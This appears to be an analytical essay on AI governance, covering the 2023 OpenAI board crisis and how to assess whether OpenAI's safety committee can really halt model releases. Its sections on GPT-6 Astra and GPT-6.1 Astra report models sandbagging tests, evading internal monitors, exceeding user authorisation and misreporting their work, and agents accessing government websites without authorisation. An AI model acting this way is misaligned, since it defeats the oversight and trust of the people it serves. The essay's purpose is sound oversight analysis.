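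OpenAI had probably amended the bylaws by then, since the 2016 version allowed at most seven directors and the board had nine in early 2023. The rule on removal seems not to have changed. Reuters' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (2023) reported that only directors could remove or elect directors. *Non-profit motives*, an article published just after the dismissal, said this took a majority of them.

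If removal took four votes, each of the four directors who voted for it had the formal power to block it. Had one of them changed their mind, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed. Nobody outside the board had a vote, including Microsoft, which had invested billions.

The four owed that position partly to vacancies. Three directors left during 2023, and on a board of nine the four would have needed a fifth vote. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

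### How the decision came undone

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman, removes Brockman as chair and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
| 18–19 November | Microsoft prepares a subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff. The directors briefly discuss a merger with Anthropic. Altman negotiates to return, but the board appoints Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. |
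| Monday 20 November | Microsoft announces that it is hiring Altman and Brockman. A letter threatening to leave unless the board resigns gathers the signatures of 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees. Sutskever signs it too. |
| 21–22 November | Altman returns as chief executive under a new board: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the company had finished the legal work for the subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal, according to The American Bazaar. By the time the staff letter circulated, the people signing it had another place to work.

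Many of them also had money at stake. Jones (2023) noted in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* that the crisis threatened a deal for insiders to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Outside investors also wanted Altman back. Some considered suing, though the nonprofit's control made this difficult, according to Reuters. One observer quoted in Fortune said investors had little formal say but "a lot to say because they provide the capital".

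Sutskever's change of side didn't give Altman's supporters a majority on the board. Altman and Brockman were no longer directors, so a majority of the remaining four was three, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still have refused to bring Altman back. Nobody outvoted them, and nobody else had the right to remove them. Altman told the jury in 2026 that he came back at the board's invitation (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). That is formally correct, because the voting rule didn't change that week and the directors used it to reverse their own decision.

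GeekWire also describes a text thread in which Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed candidates for the new board. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, rejected Diane Greene, the former chief executive of Google Cloud, with a "strong, strong no".

### What witnesses added in 2026

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put most of the people involved under oath. Toner testified that the directors had acted because of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter screenshots and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

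The directors therefore relied heavily on two executives. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". He put it into a 52-page memo, which he sent only to the three outside directors because he thought that if Altman knew of their discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

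Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. In his deposition, Sutskever said he hadn't thought to check her accounts with several of the people they concerned, including her account of a dispute over a model's safety review. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced", and said he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

Toner's testimony points to similar weaknesses. The board hadn't heard Altman's or Brockman's side, pulled their personnel files or sought input from Microsoft, according to live coverage by Field and colleagues. Some of this secrecy was hard to avoid, because directors who believe an executive will defeat an inquiry once he hears of it can't easily interview him first. But they could have prepared an explanation to give right after the vote, and they seem not to have. In their public statement, which Fan and Nguyen quote, they said only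 that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this hindered its work.

While the board stayed silent, others gave their own accounts. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Nadella said he never got an explanation and called the episode "amateur city", The American Bazaar reports. Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal", said the board gave little justification for it, and denied being dishonest, according to Quartz (2026).

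The board had put Murati in charge of the company, but she helped to reverse its decision. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Toner said that conversations with Murati had been a significant factor in the decision, but that afterwards Murati was "remarkably passive" and didn't tell her own team about them. The Verge (2026) describes texts in which Murati confirmed to Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. Early on the Monday, she told Scott that they were "close to having the board resign".

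On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains that the jury's finding was about timing, not whether OpenAI had acted lawfully. Musk, who had asked the court to remove Altman, among other things, said he would appeal.

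### Counting staff and Microsoft as players

Under the board's formal rule, a director is decisive when exactly three of the other five vote for dismissal, which happens in 10 of the 32 ways those five can vote. The rule left out the staff and Microsoft, whose cooperation the board needed. A model that includes them treats each as a single player who can accept or resist a dismissal.

How much difference this makes depends on whether Microsoft or the staff could have undone a dismissal alone. Perhaps they could have done it only together, since staff can't easily leave as a group unless somebody will hire them, and Microsoft can't hire people who want to stay. Or perhaps each could have done it alone, because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and the staff could have found other employers. The table gives each player's chance of being decisive if every player decides by coin toss.

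| | Bylaws alone | Staff and Microsoft can undo it only together | Either can undo it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each director | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Staff | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Dismissals that hold | 34% | 26% | 9% |

If either the staff or Microsoft can undo a dismissal, a director has a quarter of the power that the bylaws suggest, and less than half as much as either of them. In November 2023 both resisted. Whether it takes one or both to undo a dismissal, no director could then make this one hold, even with every other director's support. The four directors who had each been decisive on Friday had lost that power by Monday, although their legal rights hadn't changed.

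Treating the staff as one player leaves out how they came to act together. One employee's resignation changes little, and most people won't give up valuable shares in protest. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $1 million if everybody stays, and lose value in proportion to how many colleagues leave. Another company offers the same salary plus $400,000. The employee should stay if they expect fewer than 60% of their colleagues to leave, and go if they expect more. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, and a letter with hundreds of signatures can move a company from one to the other within hours.

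Nobody knows how many of the people who signed the letter would have left, because signing is much easier than resigning and the board gave in first. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* argues that the letter might have meant more if the signatories hadn't had an interest in selling their shares. That interest is a fair reason to doubt that the letter showed their opinion of Altman, but it makes their threat to leave more believable, because people with a lot of money at stake have a reason to act.

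### When a block holds

A veto holds only if the people who have to carry it out would rather comply than defy it or leave. The people who imposed it must also be willing to accept the consequences that the others threaten.

The four directors seem to have differed on whether the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. In his deposition, Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but thought it definitely wasn't true then. According to Observer, he later signed the staff letter as what he called a "Hail Mary", because he believed the company would otherwise be destroyed.

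Toner's answer is less outrageous than it sounds. A nonprofit that exists to make AI safe should be prepared to lose its company in some circumstances, and a director who can't accept that will give in to anyone who threatens it. But the employees were threatening to continue their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have had power over them, so letting OpenAI collapse would mostly have moved the danger there rather than reduced it.

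Suppose an executive would lose 100 units of value if dismissed and gain 2 by launching a vetoed model. It is in their interest to comply with the veto if they think the chance of a dismissal that sticks is above 2%. If the launch is worth 30 units, that chance has to be above 30%. An unreliable power to dismiss can therefore deter an executive from defying a veto over a minor release but fail to deter them over a flagship model, the kind most likely to be dangerous.

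Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all lost their board seats. A future committee member who expects the same may wait for overwhelming evidence before objecting, and executives can anticipate that hesitation.

OpenAI has since made it harder to dismiss its chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), drawing on documents from the trial, reports that removal now takes two thirds of the company's directors who aren't employees. It used to take a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The new rule would have denied Sutskever a vote in 2023, as he was an employee, but it wouldn't have saved Altman, because all three outside directors voted against him.

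The rule is more demanding on a larger board. When OpenAI adopted it, seven of the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If those seven were the whole board, six people could vote on dismissing Altman, four had to agree, and any three could block it. Two more directors joined both boards in July 2026, which raises the requirement to six votes out of eight. If Altman defied the Safety and Security Committee, its chair, Zico Kolter, couldn't vote on whether to dismiss him, because Kolter is only an observer on the company's board.

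The nonprofit's board could still replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Sam Altman. The memorandum with the California Attorney General guarantees the board's power to replace them. This process would take longer than the single vote of 2023 and give staff and investors more time to organise.

OpenAI could easily fix this by exempting deliberate defiance of the committee from the two-thirds rule. A majority of the nonprofit's board could then dismiss any executive who launched a model the committee had blocked. Staff could still revolt, but the two-thirds rule would no longer be a second obstacle.

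### Three explanations, and what they imply for one release

Many people concluded that formal control gives a board little power against investors and staff. *Non-profit motives* judged a structure designed to resist investors to be unworkable. Ann Lipton, a business law professor, told Bloomberg Law that nobody would invest in the for-profit side of such a hybrid again "without greater oversight power". But investors have since put far more money into OpenAI, and the nonprofit has kept its formal control. Still, the new dismissal rule suggests that those who negotiated the restructuring didn't want a repeat of November 2023.

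A more hopeful explanation is that this board prepared badly, since other boards could avoid its mistakes. It named two chief executives in three days, never gave the staff a reason they could assess, and didn't consult its main partner, Microsoft. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some employees, but Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the evidence and knew it better than almost anyone, and both still ended up helping Altman return. Sutskever says he did so to save the company, not because he had decided that Altman was honest. It might have helped more to choose a successor whom the staff respected and to talk to Microsoft before Microsoft made its own plans.

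Another possibility is that the board was wrong and the staff corrected it. The memo relied on second-hand accounts. An inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale found in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether it justified removal. Schizer, the governance expert for Musk's side, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission.

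Even if the outcome was right, the way it came about is worrying. The employees hadn't seen the evidence when they signed, so they would probably have written much the same letter if the memo had been entirely correct. This kind of reversal could therefore undo a board's correct decisions as well as its mistakes.

| If in November 2023 … | then a veto on one release should … |
|---|---|
| formal control was empty against capital and staff | hold when delay is cheap, and fail when it threatens a major launch or share sale |
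| the board prepared and explained badly | hold even for a major launch, if the committee has checked its evidence and gives its reasons |
| the staff corrected a mistaken board | hold when employees think the objection is sound, and fail when they don't |

An ordinary delay could hold under all three explanations, because it affects people much less than losing their chief executive. If a month's delay takes 1% off the value of an employee's $1 million in shares, the employee loses $10,000, and few people would resign over that. Microsoft would be unlikely to set up a subsidiary over it either. A committee that halts a release also leaves the chief executive in place, so employees don't have to choose between two leaders.

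The explanations differ most in what they predict for a long halt to a flagship model when a rival is about to launch and employees are waiting to sell shares. We can't tell from November 2023 which is right, because extreme pressure and poor preparation occurred together. It is prudent to expect strong resistance and prepare for it. The committee should have a written explanation ready for staff within an hour of its decision. The explanation should include as much of the test evidence as the committee can safely share and state what the company must do to get the halt lifted.

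The developer can reduce the pressure in advance. It could schedule employee share sales so that they don't depend on a particular launch, and require its main investors and suppliers to agree that a safety halt isn't a breach of contract. Those investors and suppliers could also promise not to recruit its staff as a group during a halt, though competition law might limit that promise and an investor would want something in return. These agreements have to be negotiated before a committee blocks a launch, because Microsoft needed only a day to offer OpenAI's employees jobs.

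## Reading the record: what used and unused vetoes show

An order to halt a flagship model would properly test a committee's power, but outsiders may wait years to see one. Until then, their only evidence is usually a series of launches with few or no known objections.

Suppose a safety committee has reviewed 20 launches and stopped none. Its members may have kept quiet about their doubts because they knew management would ignore an objection. They may have agreed with every launch, either because all 20 were sound or because they share management's blind spots. Or managers may take the committee so seriously that they never bring it a launch it would refuse. A committee that management ignores can therefore have the same record as one it takes seriously, so the number of vetoes is a poor measure of a committee's influence.

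### Vetoes that work without being used

In an anticipated veto, a proposal's sponsors change or drop it because they expect someone to block it. The political scientist Charles Cameron studied this in *Veto Bargaining* (2000), which covers American presidents from Harry Truman to George H. W. Bush. If a president vetoes a bill, Congress needs two thirds of each house to pass it anyway. Presidents vetoed only a few bills in every hundred, but most bills are minor, and vetoes were far more common on major legislation when the other party controlled Congress. When a president threatened a veto, Congress usually made concessions and the president then usually signed the bill, so those concessions don't appear in a count of vetoes.

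In Cameron's account, vetoes happen largely because Congress isn't sure what the president will accept. If it knew, it would rarely pass a bill that was certain to fail, unless it wanted to embarrass the president. Presidents can also use an early veto to build a reputation for toughness and get better offers later.

The same logic applies to a launch. Suppose management wants to release a model at once, but doesn't know whether the committee will insist on two or six more weeks of testing. If management offers too little, the committee refuses and the launch is delayed by ten weeks. The committee will always accept six weeks. If *p* is the chance that it will insist on six, offering two weeks leads to an average delay of 2(1 − *p*) + 10*p* weeks, which is less than six only when *p* is below one half.

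A strict committee with a lenient reputation will therefore block the first launch, and management will offer it six weeks of testing for every launch after that. Its record will show one veto and then none for years, although it gets the testing it wants each year. A lenient committee with a strict reputation will also get six weeks, without ever objecting. But a record of one veto and then none could also come from a committee that blocked a launch and then lost the members who had voted to block it.

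Cameron could compare periods when the president and Congress were likely to disagree with periods when they weren't. An assessor with access to a developer's files could make a similar comparison. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2026, is probably harder to satisfy than most directors. If launch proposals became more cautious after he joined while formal objections stayed as rare as before, a plausible explanation would be that the company was changing its proposals to avoid a veto. But the assessor would need many proposals from before and after, because a company's caution also changes for other reasons.

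### What Zico Kolter has disclosed

Almost everything the public knows about how the SSC has used its power to halt releases comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that in November 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter answered much the same question under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, adds that many other delays happened because the committee asked for information or more data before its final review. Kolter also said the committee met no pushback when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, also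 reported the two formal requests.

This is decent evidence that the SSC's veto is more than nominal. Kolter was describing his own committee, in a trial where OpenAI benefited from looking well governed, but he was under oath and gave a number that could be checked against the company's files.

The delays caused by the committee's questions may reveal more than the formal requests. If the company delays a model while the committee reads more data, it is treating the review as a requirement for launch. A right of approval works the same way in practice, whatever the unpublished contract provides. However, managers may be waiting only out of courtesy and could stop when a launch is urgent.

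The absence of pushback is harder to interpret. Managers may have accepted that the committee had the final say, agreed with both requests, or thought the delays too short to argue about. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, so staff may have spotted the problems first and might have persuaded management without the committee. A veto matters most when management objects to it, which by Kolter's account hasn't happened yet.

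Even Not For Private Gain called the testimony encouraging and rated the company compliant with the clause on halting releases. That seems fair, but in his published answers Kolter didn't identify the two models or say how long the delays lasted or what management had planned to do. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether the committee changed the outcome or asked for a delay that would have happened anyway.

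### Clearing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced late that month that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The first decision came about four weeks after OpenAI paused some of its internal work on Astra. OpenAI announced that pause in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company judged on 1 September that its safeguards were good enough for release. Neither document mentions the SSC.

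OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, contains the clearest statement about who decided. According to the card, an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. The chief executive or a designate makes this decision, so "leadership" most likely means Sam Altman or someone he chose. The SSC probably held its own review too, since Kolter had described a final review as a normal step, and if it did, it let the launch go ahead.

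A careful committee could have decided either way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was harder to monitor. It could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

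OpenAI also limited the first release. Some cybersecurity customers got access on launch day and other paying customers were to follow, but users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Outsiders can't tell from the launch alone whether the SSC asked for some of these limits or management planned all of them from the start.

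### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced the second decision through its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for how it reported its work to them. Jain described a trade-off between a lazy model that stops at every obstacle and one that never stops and may do things nobody has allowed. The new version was less lazy than earlier ones.

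NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes those concerns to OpenAI's researchers. Neither news report mentions the SSC, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a document naming who made the decision.

Management probably held the model back on its staff's advice. If the committee's members also wanted that, they got the outcome they wanted, but this doesn't show that they decided it. Management had several reasons of its own. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. At Astra's launch, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that OpenAI must be willing to slow down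 or withhold further scaling when it isn't confident enough about safety.

Managers may instead have chosen the delay themselves because they expected the SSC to object, or the SSC may have asked for it privately and let the company announce it. OpenAI's files could probably show which explanation is right.

| Who or what caused the decision | What the files should contain |
|---|---|
| Management's own judgement | A decision to hold the model before anyone consulted the committee, with no discussion of how it would react |
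| Fear of an objection | Messages or drafts in which managers discuss what the committee would accept |
| The committee | A launch plan that still had a date when the committee objected |

The commercial stakes of the two decisions also differed. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first new flagship in just over a year. GPT-6.1 Astra would have upgraded a model the company had been selling for less than four weeks, so customers still had something nearly as new to buy. Holding back the upgrade was the right decision if Jain's account is accurate, but it is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if the SSC tried to stop its next flagship.

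### How much two delays should change an assessor's mind

A calculation with invented rates shows how an assessor can learn from a record like the SSC's. Suppose a real veto delays 5% of the launches the committee reviews, a token veto delays 0.5%, and the assessor starts out thinking the veto is equally likely to be real or token.

A delay is ten times as likely if the veto is real (5% against 0.5%), so each delay multiplies the odds that the veto is real by 10. A review without a delay is slightly less likely if the veto is real (95% against 99.5%), so each one multiplies those odds by about 0.955.

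| Delays in 20 reviews | Odds that the veto is real | Chance that the veto is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 to 1 | 28% |
| 1 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 43 to 1 | 98% |

Twenty launches without a delay are weak evidence against a real veto. Two delays in 20 reviews would look almost conclusive in favor of one, but Kolter gave the number of formal requests, not the number of reviews. If the two delays came from 100 reviews, the chance of a real veto would be only about 52%, almost the same as the assessor's starting estimate.

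The calculation also leaves out committees that have an effect because managers fear their veto. Suppose such a committee delays only 0.5% of launches, because managers have already removed the ones it would refuse, and the assessor initially considers a real, a token and a feared veto equally likely. The chance that the committee has some effect, through either a real or a feared veto, is then two thirds. After 20 reviews without a delay, it is still 58%. A record without delays can't distinguish a feared committee from a token one, since both delay launches at the same rate.

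### Cheap delays and costly ones

Two delays in 20 reviews are also much weaker evidence of a real veto if management tolerates short delays and resists long ones. Suppose 16 of the reviews concern minor updates, which can be delayed with little harm to the business, and four concern major launches. A real veto delays 5% of each kind. A tolerated veto delays 5% of the minor updates but only 0.5% of the major launches, because managers talk the committee out of any delay that would do the business serious harm. A token veto delays 0.5% of each kind. The assessor again starts by treating the three types of veto as equally likely.

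| What happened in the 20 reviews | Real | Tolerated | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| No delays | 21% | 25% | 53% |
| Two minor updates delayed | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| One minor update and one major launch delayed | 88% | 10% | 2% |

After two cheap delays, the assessor can almost rule out a token veto but is still less than 50% confident that the committee could stop a major launch. If one of the two delays had been costly, that confidence would be 88%. More cheap delays wouldn't help the assessor tell a real veto from a tolerated one, because both produce them at the same rate.

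Nobody has published how long the SSC's two delays lasted or what they cost. If both lasted a few days, the committee could be in the third row of the table. If one held up a flagship model for a month against management's wishes, the committee would belong in the fourth row, and OpenAI would have a good reason to publicise the delay.

A delay is also weaker evidence that a veto works if management would have ordered it anyway. Kolter's testimony is therefore consistent with a strong committee, one that management tolerates, or one that happened to agree with management twice. It is hard to reconcile with a committee that does nothing, unless there were very many reviews.

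### Power held and power used in the Pirate Party

With complete records, an assessor can separate the power people had from the power they used. Kling and colleagues did this for the Pirate Party's online platform, where members could delegate their votes. The platform recorded every vote under a pseudonym, which allowed three comparisons:

- Formal power is a member's score on the Banzhaf or Shapley-Shubik index.
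- Potential power is how often a member really held enough votes to decide a result, given how everyone else voted.
- Exercised power is how often the result would have been different without that member's votes.

Both standard indices understated the potential power of members with many delegated votes. But these members reversed the result in only about one in three of the votes they could have decided. Without any delegated votes, 84.9% of results would have been the same. Someone who looked only at the results would have thought these members hardly mattered, even though the rules seemed to let a handful of them run the party.

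Kling and colleagues suggest that social pressure may explain some of this restraint, since a member with a hundred votes knows that voting no will probably defeat a proposal. A veto holder is in the same position and may let a doubtful launch through because nobody else will share the blame for stopping it.

They chose to predict potential power instead of exercised power because members who hold back today may not keep doing so. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. A committee that has deferred to management for three years may still use its formal power to block the next model.

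For a safety committee, the closest equivalent would be to compare each launch with what management would have done without the committee. That requires a plan written before the review. The Pirate Party researchers didn't need one because they could subtract the votes, but their method takes the proposals as given, so it misses any that proposers rewrote to win over a powerful voter.

### The evidence to ask for

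Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) has already asked for some of the right records. In a letter to Altman, he asked when the SSC had learned of the security breaches behind the Hugging Face attack, and whether anyone had rejected or failed to implement its recommendations. He requested answers by 24 September, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly. He also described the SSC as a body that makes recommendations to the board. That description has been out of date since September 2024, so even people who follow the company closely can evidently lose track of the committee's powers.

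A list of rejected recommendations would expose a weak veto most quickly. An empty list would prove less, because a committee that recommends only what managers already accept will never have anything rejected. Reviewers should then ask how often management disagreed at first, and what happened next.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Launch plans from before and after each review | Whether the committee changed anything, including plans that management revised before a vote |
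| Dated objections, with the name of whoever raised each one first | Whether the committee found the problem or repeated what staff had already told management |
| The length and estimated cost of each delay | Whether the veto holds only when delay is cheap |
| Every disagreement between management and the committee, and its outcome | Whether management gives way when it wants to launch |
| The total number of reviews | How rare the delays are |

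The launch plans are the most valuable of these because they can reveal both actual and anticipated vetoes, but they are also the easiest to manipulate. A manager who knows that an assessor will compare the two versions can propose a launch date two weeks too early, then accept a two-week delay so that the committee appears to have influence. The assessor should therefore check the proposed date against engineering schedules, which people write for other purposes and are less likely to falsify.

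Disagreements are the next best evidence, even if there are only a few. An assessor can learn much more about the veto from one launch that management wanted, the committee opposed and the company then held back than from twenty on which everyone agreed. The evidence is stronger still if the delay was expensive.

OpenAI already keeps a public change log for the Astra system card. On 9 September, six days after the launch, it recorded there that it had expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, including the point that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. A similar log of the changes the SSC requested would let an assessor check much of what Kolter said in court.

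### What to keep confidential

Some of this material should stay private. The published account of Astra's safeguards is a summary of the internal report, and OpenAI left out details that could help attackers. Publishing minutes of a discussion about how a model evades its monitors would carry the same risk. Directors may also speak less freely if they expect their doubts to be made public, and managers may bring the committee less bad news.

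Publicity could even make the veto harder to use. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If investors learned of every delay the same day, each one could move the share price, and directors might hesitate to ask for a week's delay that they would readily request in private.

None of this justifies keeping the basic numbers secret. Kolter cited confidentiality in November 2025 but gave a count in open court six months later, with no apparent harm. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of reviews or the number and total length of delays. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to include when and how the SSC used its authority. Waiting about six months to publish the figures would remove most of their effect on the market.

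The detailed files could go to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring agreements already require OpenAI's leaders to meet regularly with their offices, although nothing about the content of those meetings is public. A state official could read the launch plans and objections in confidence, then say publicly whether the committee had ever changed a decision that management wanted to keep.

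Publishing only the number of delays would be risky, because a committee could raise it by requesting a few harmless ones. A serious disagreement over a major launch is much harder to fake. If OpenAI discloses just one more fact about the SSC, it should be how many such disagreements there have been and how each ended.
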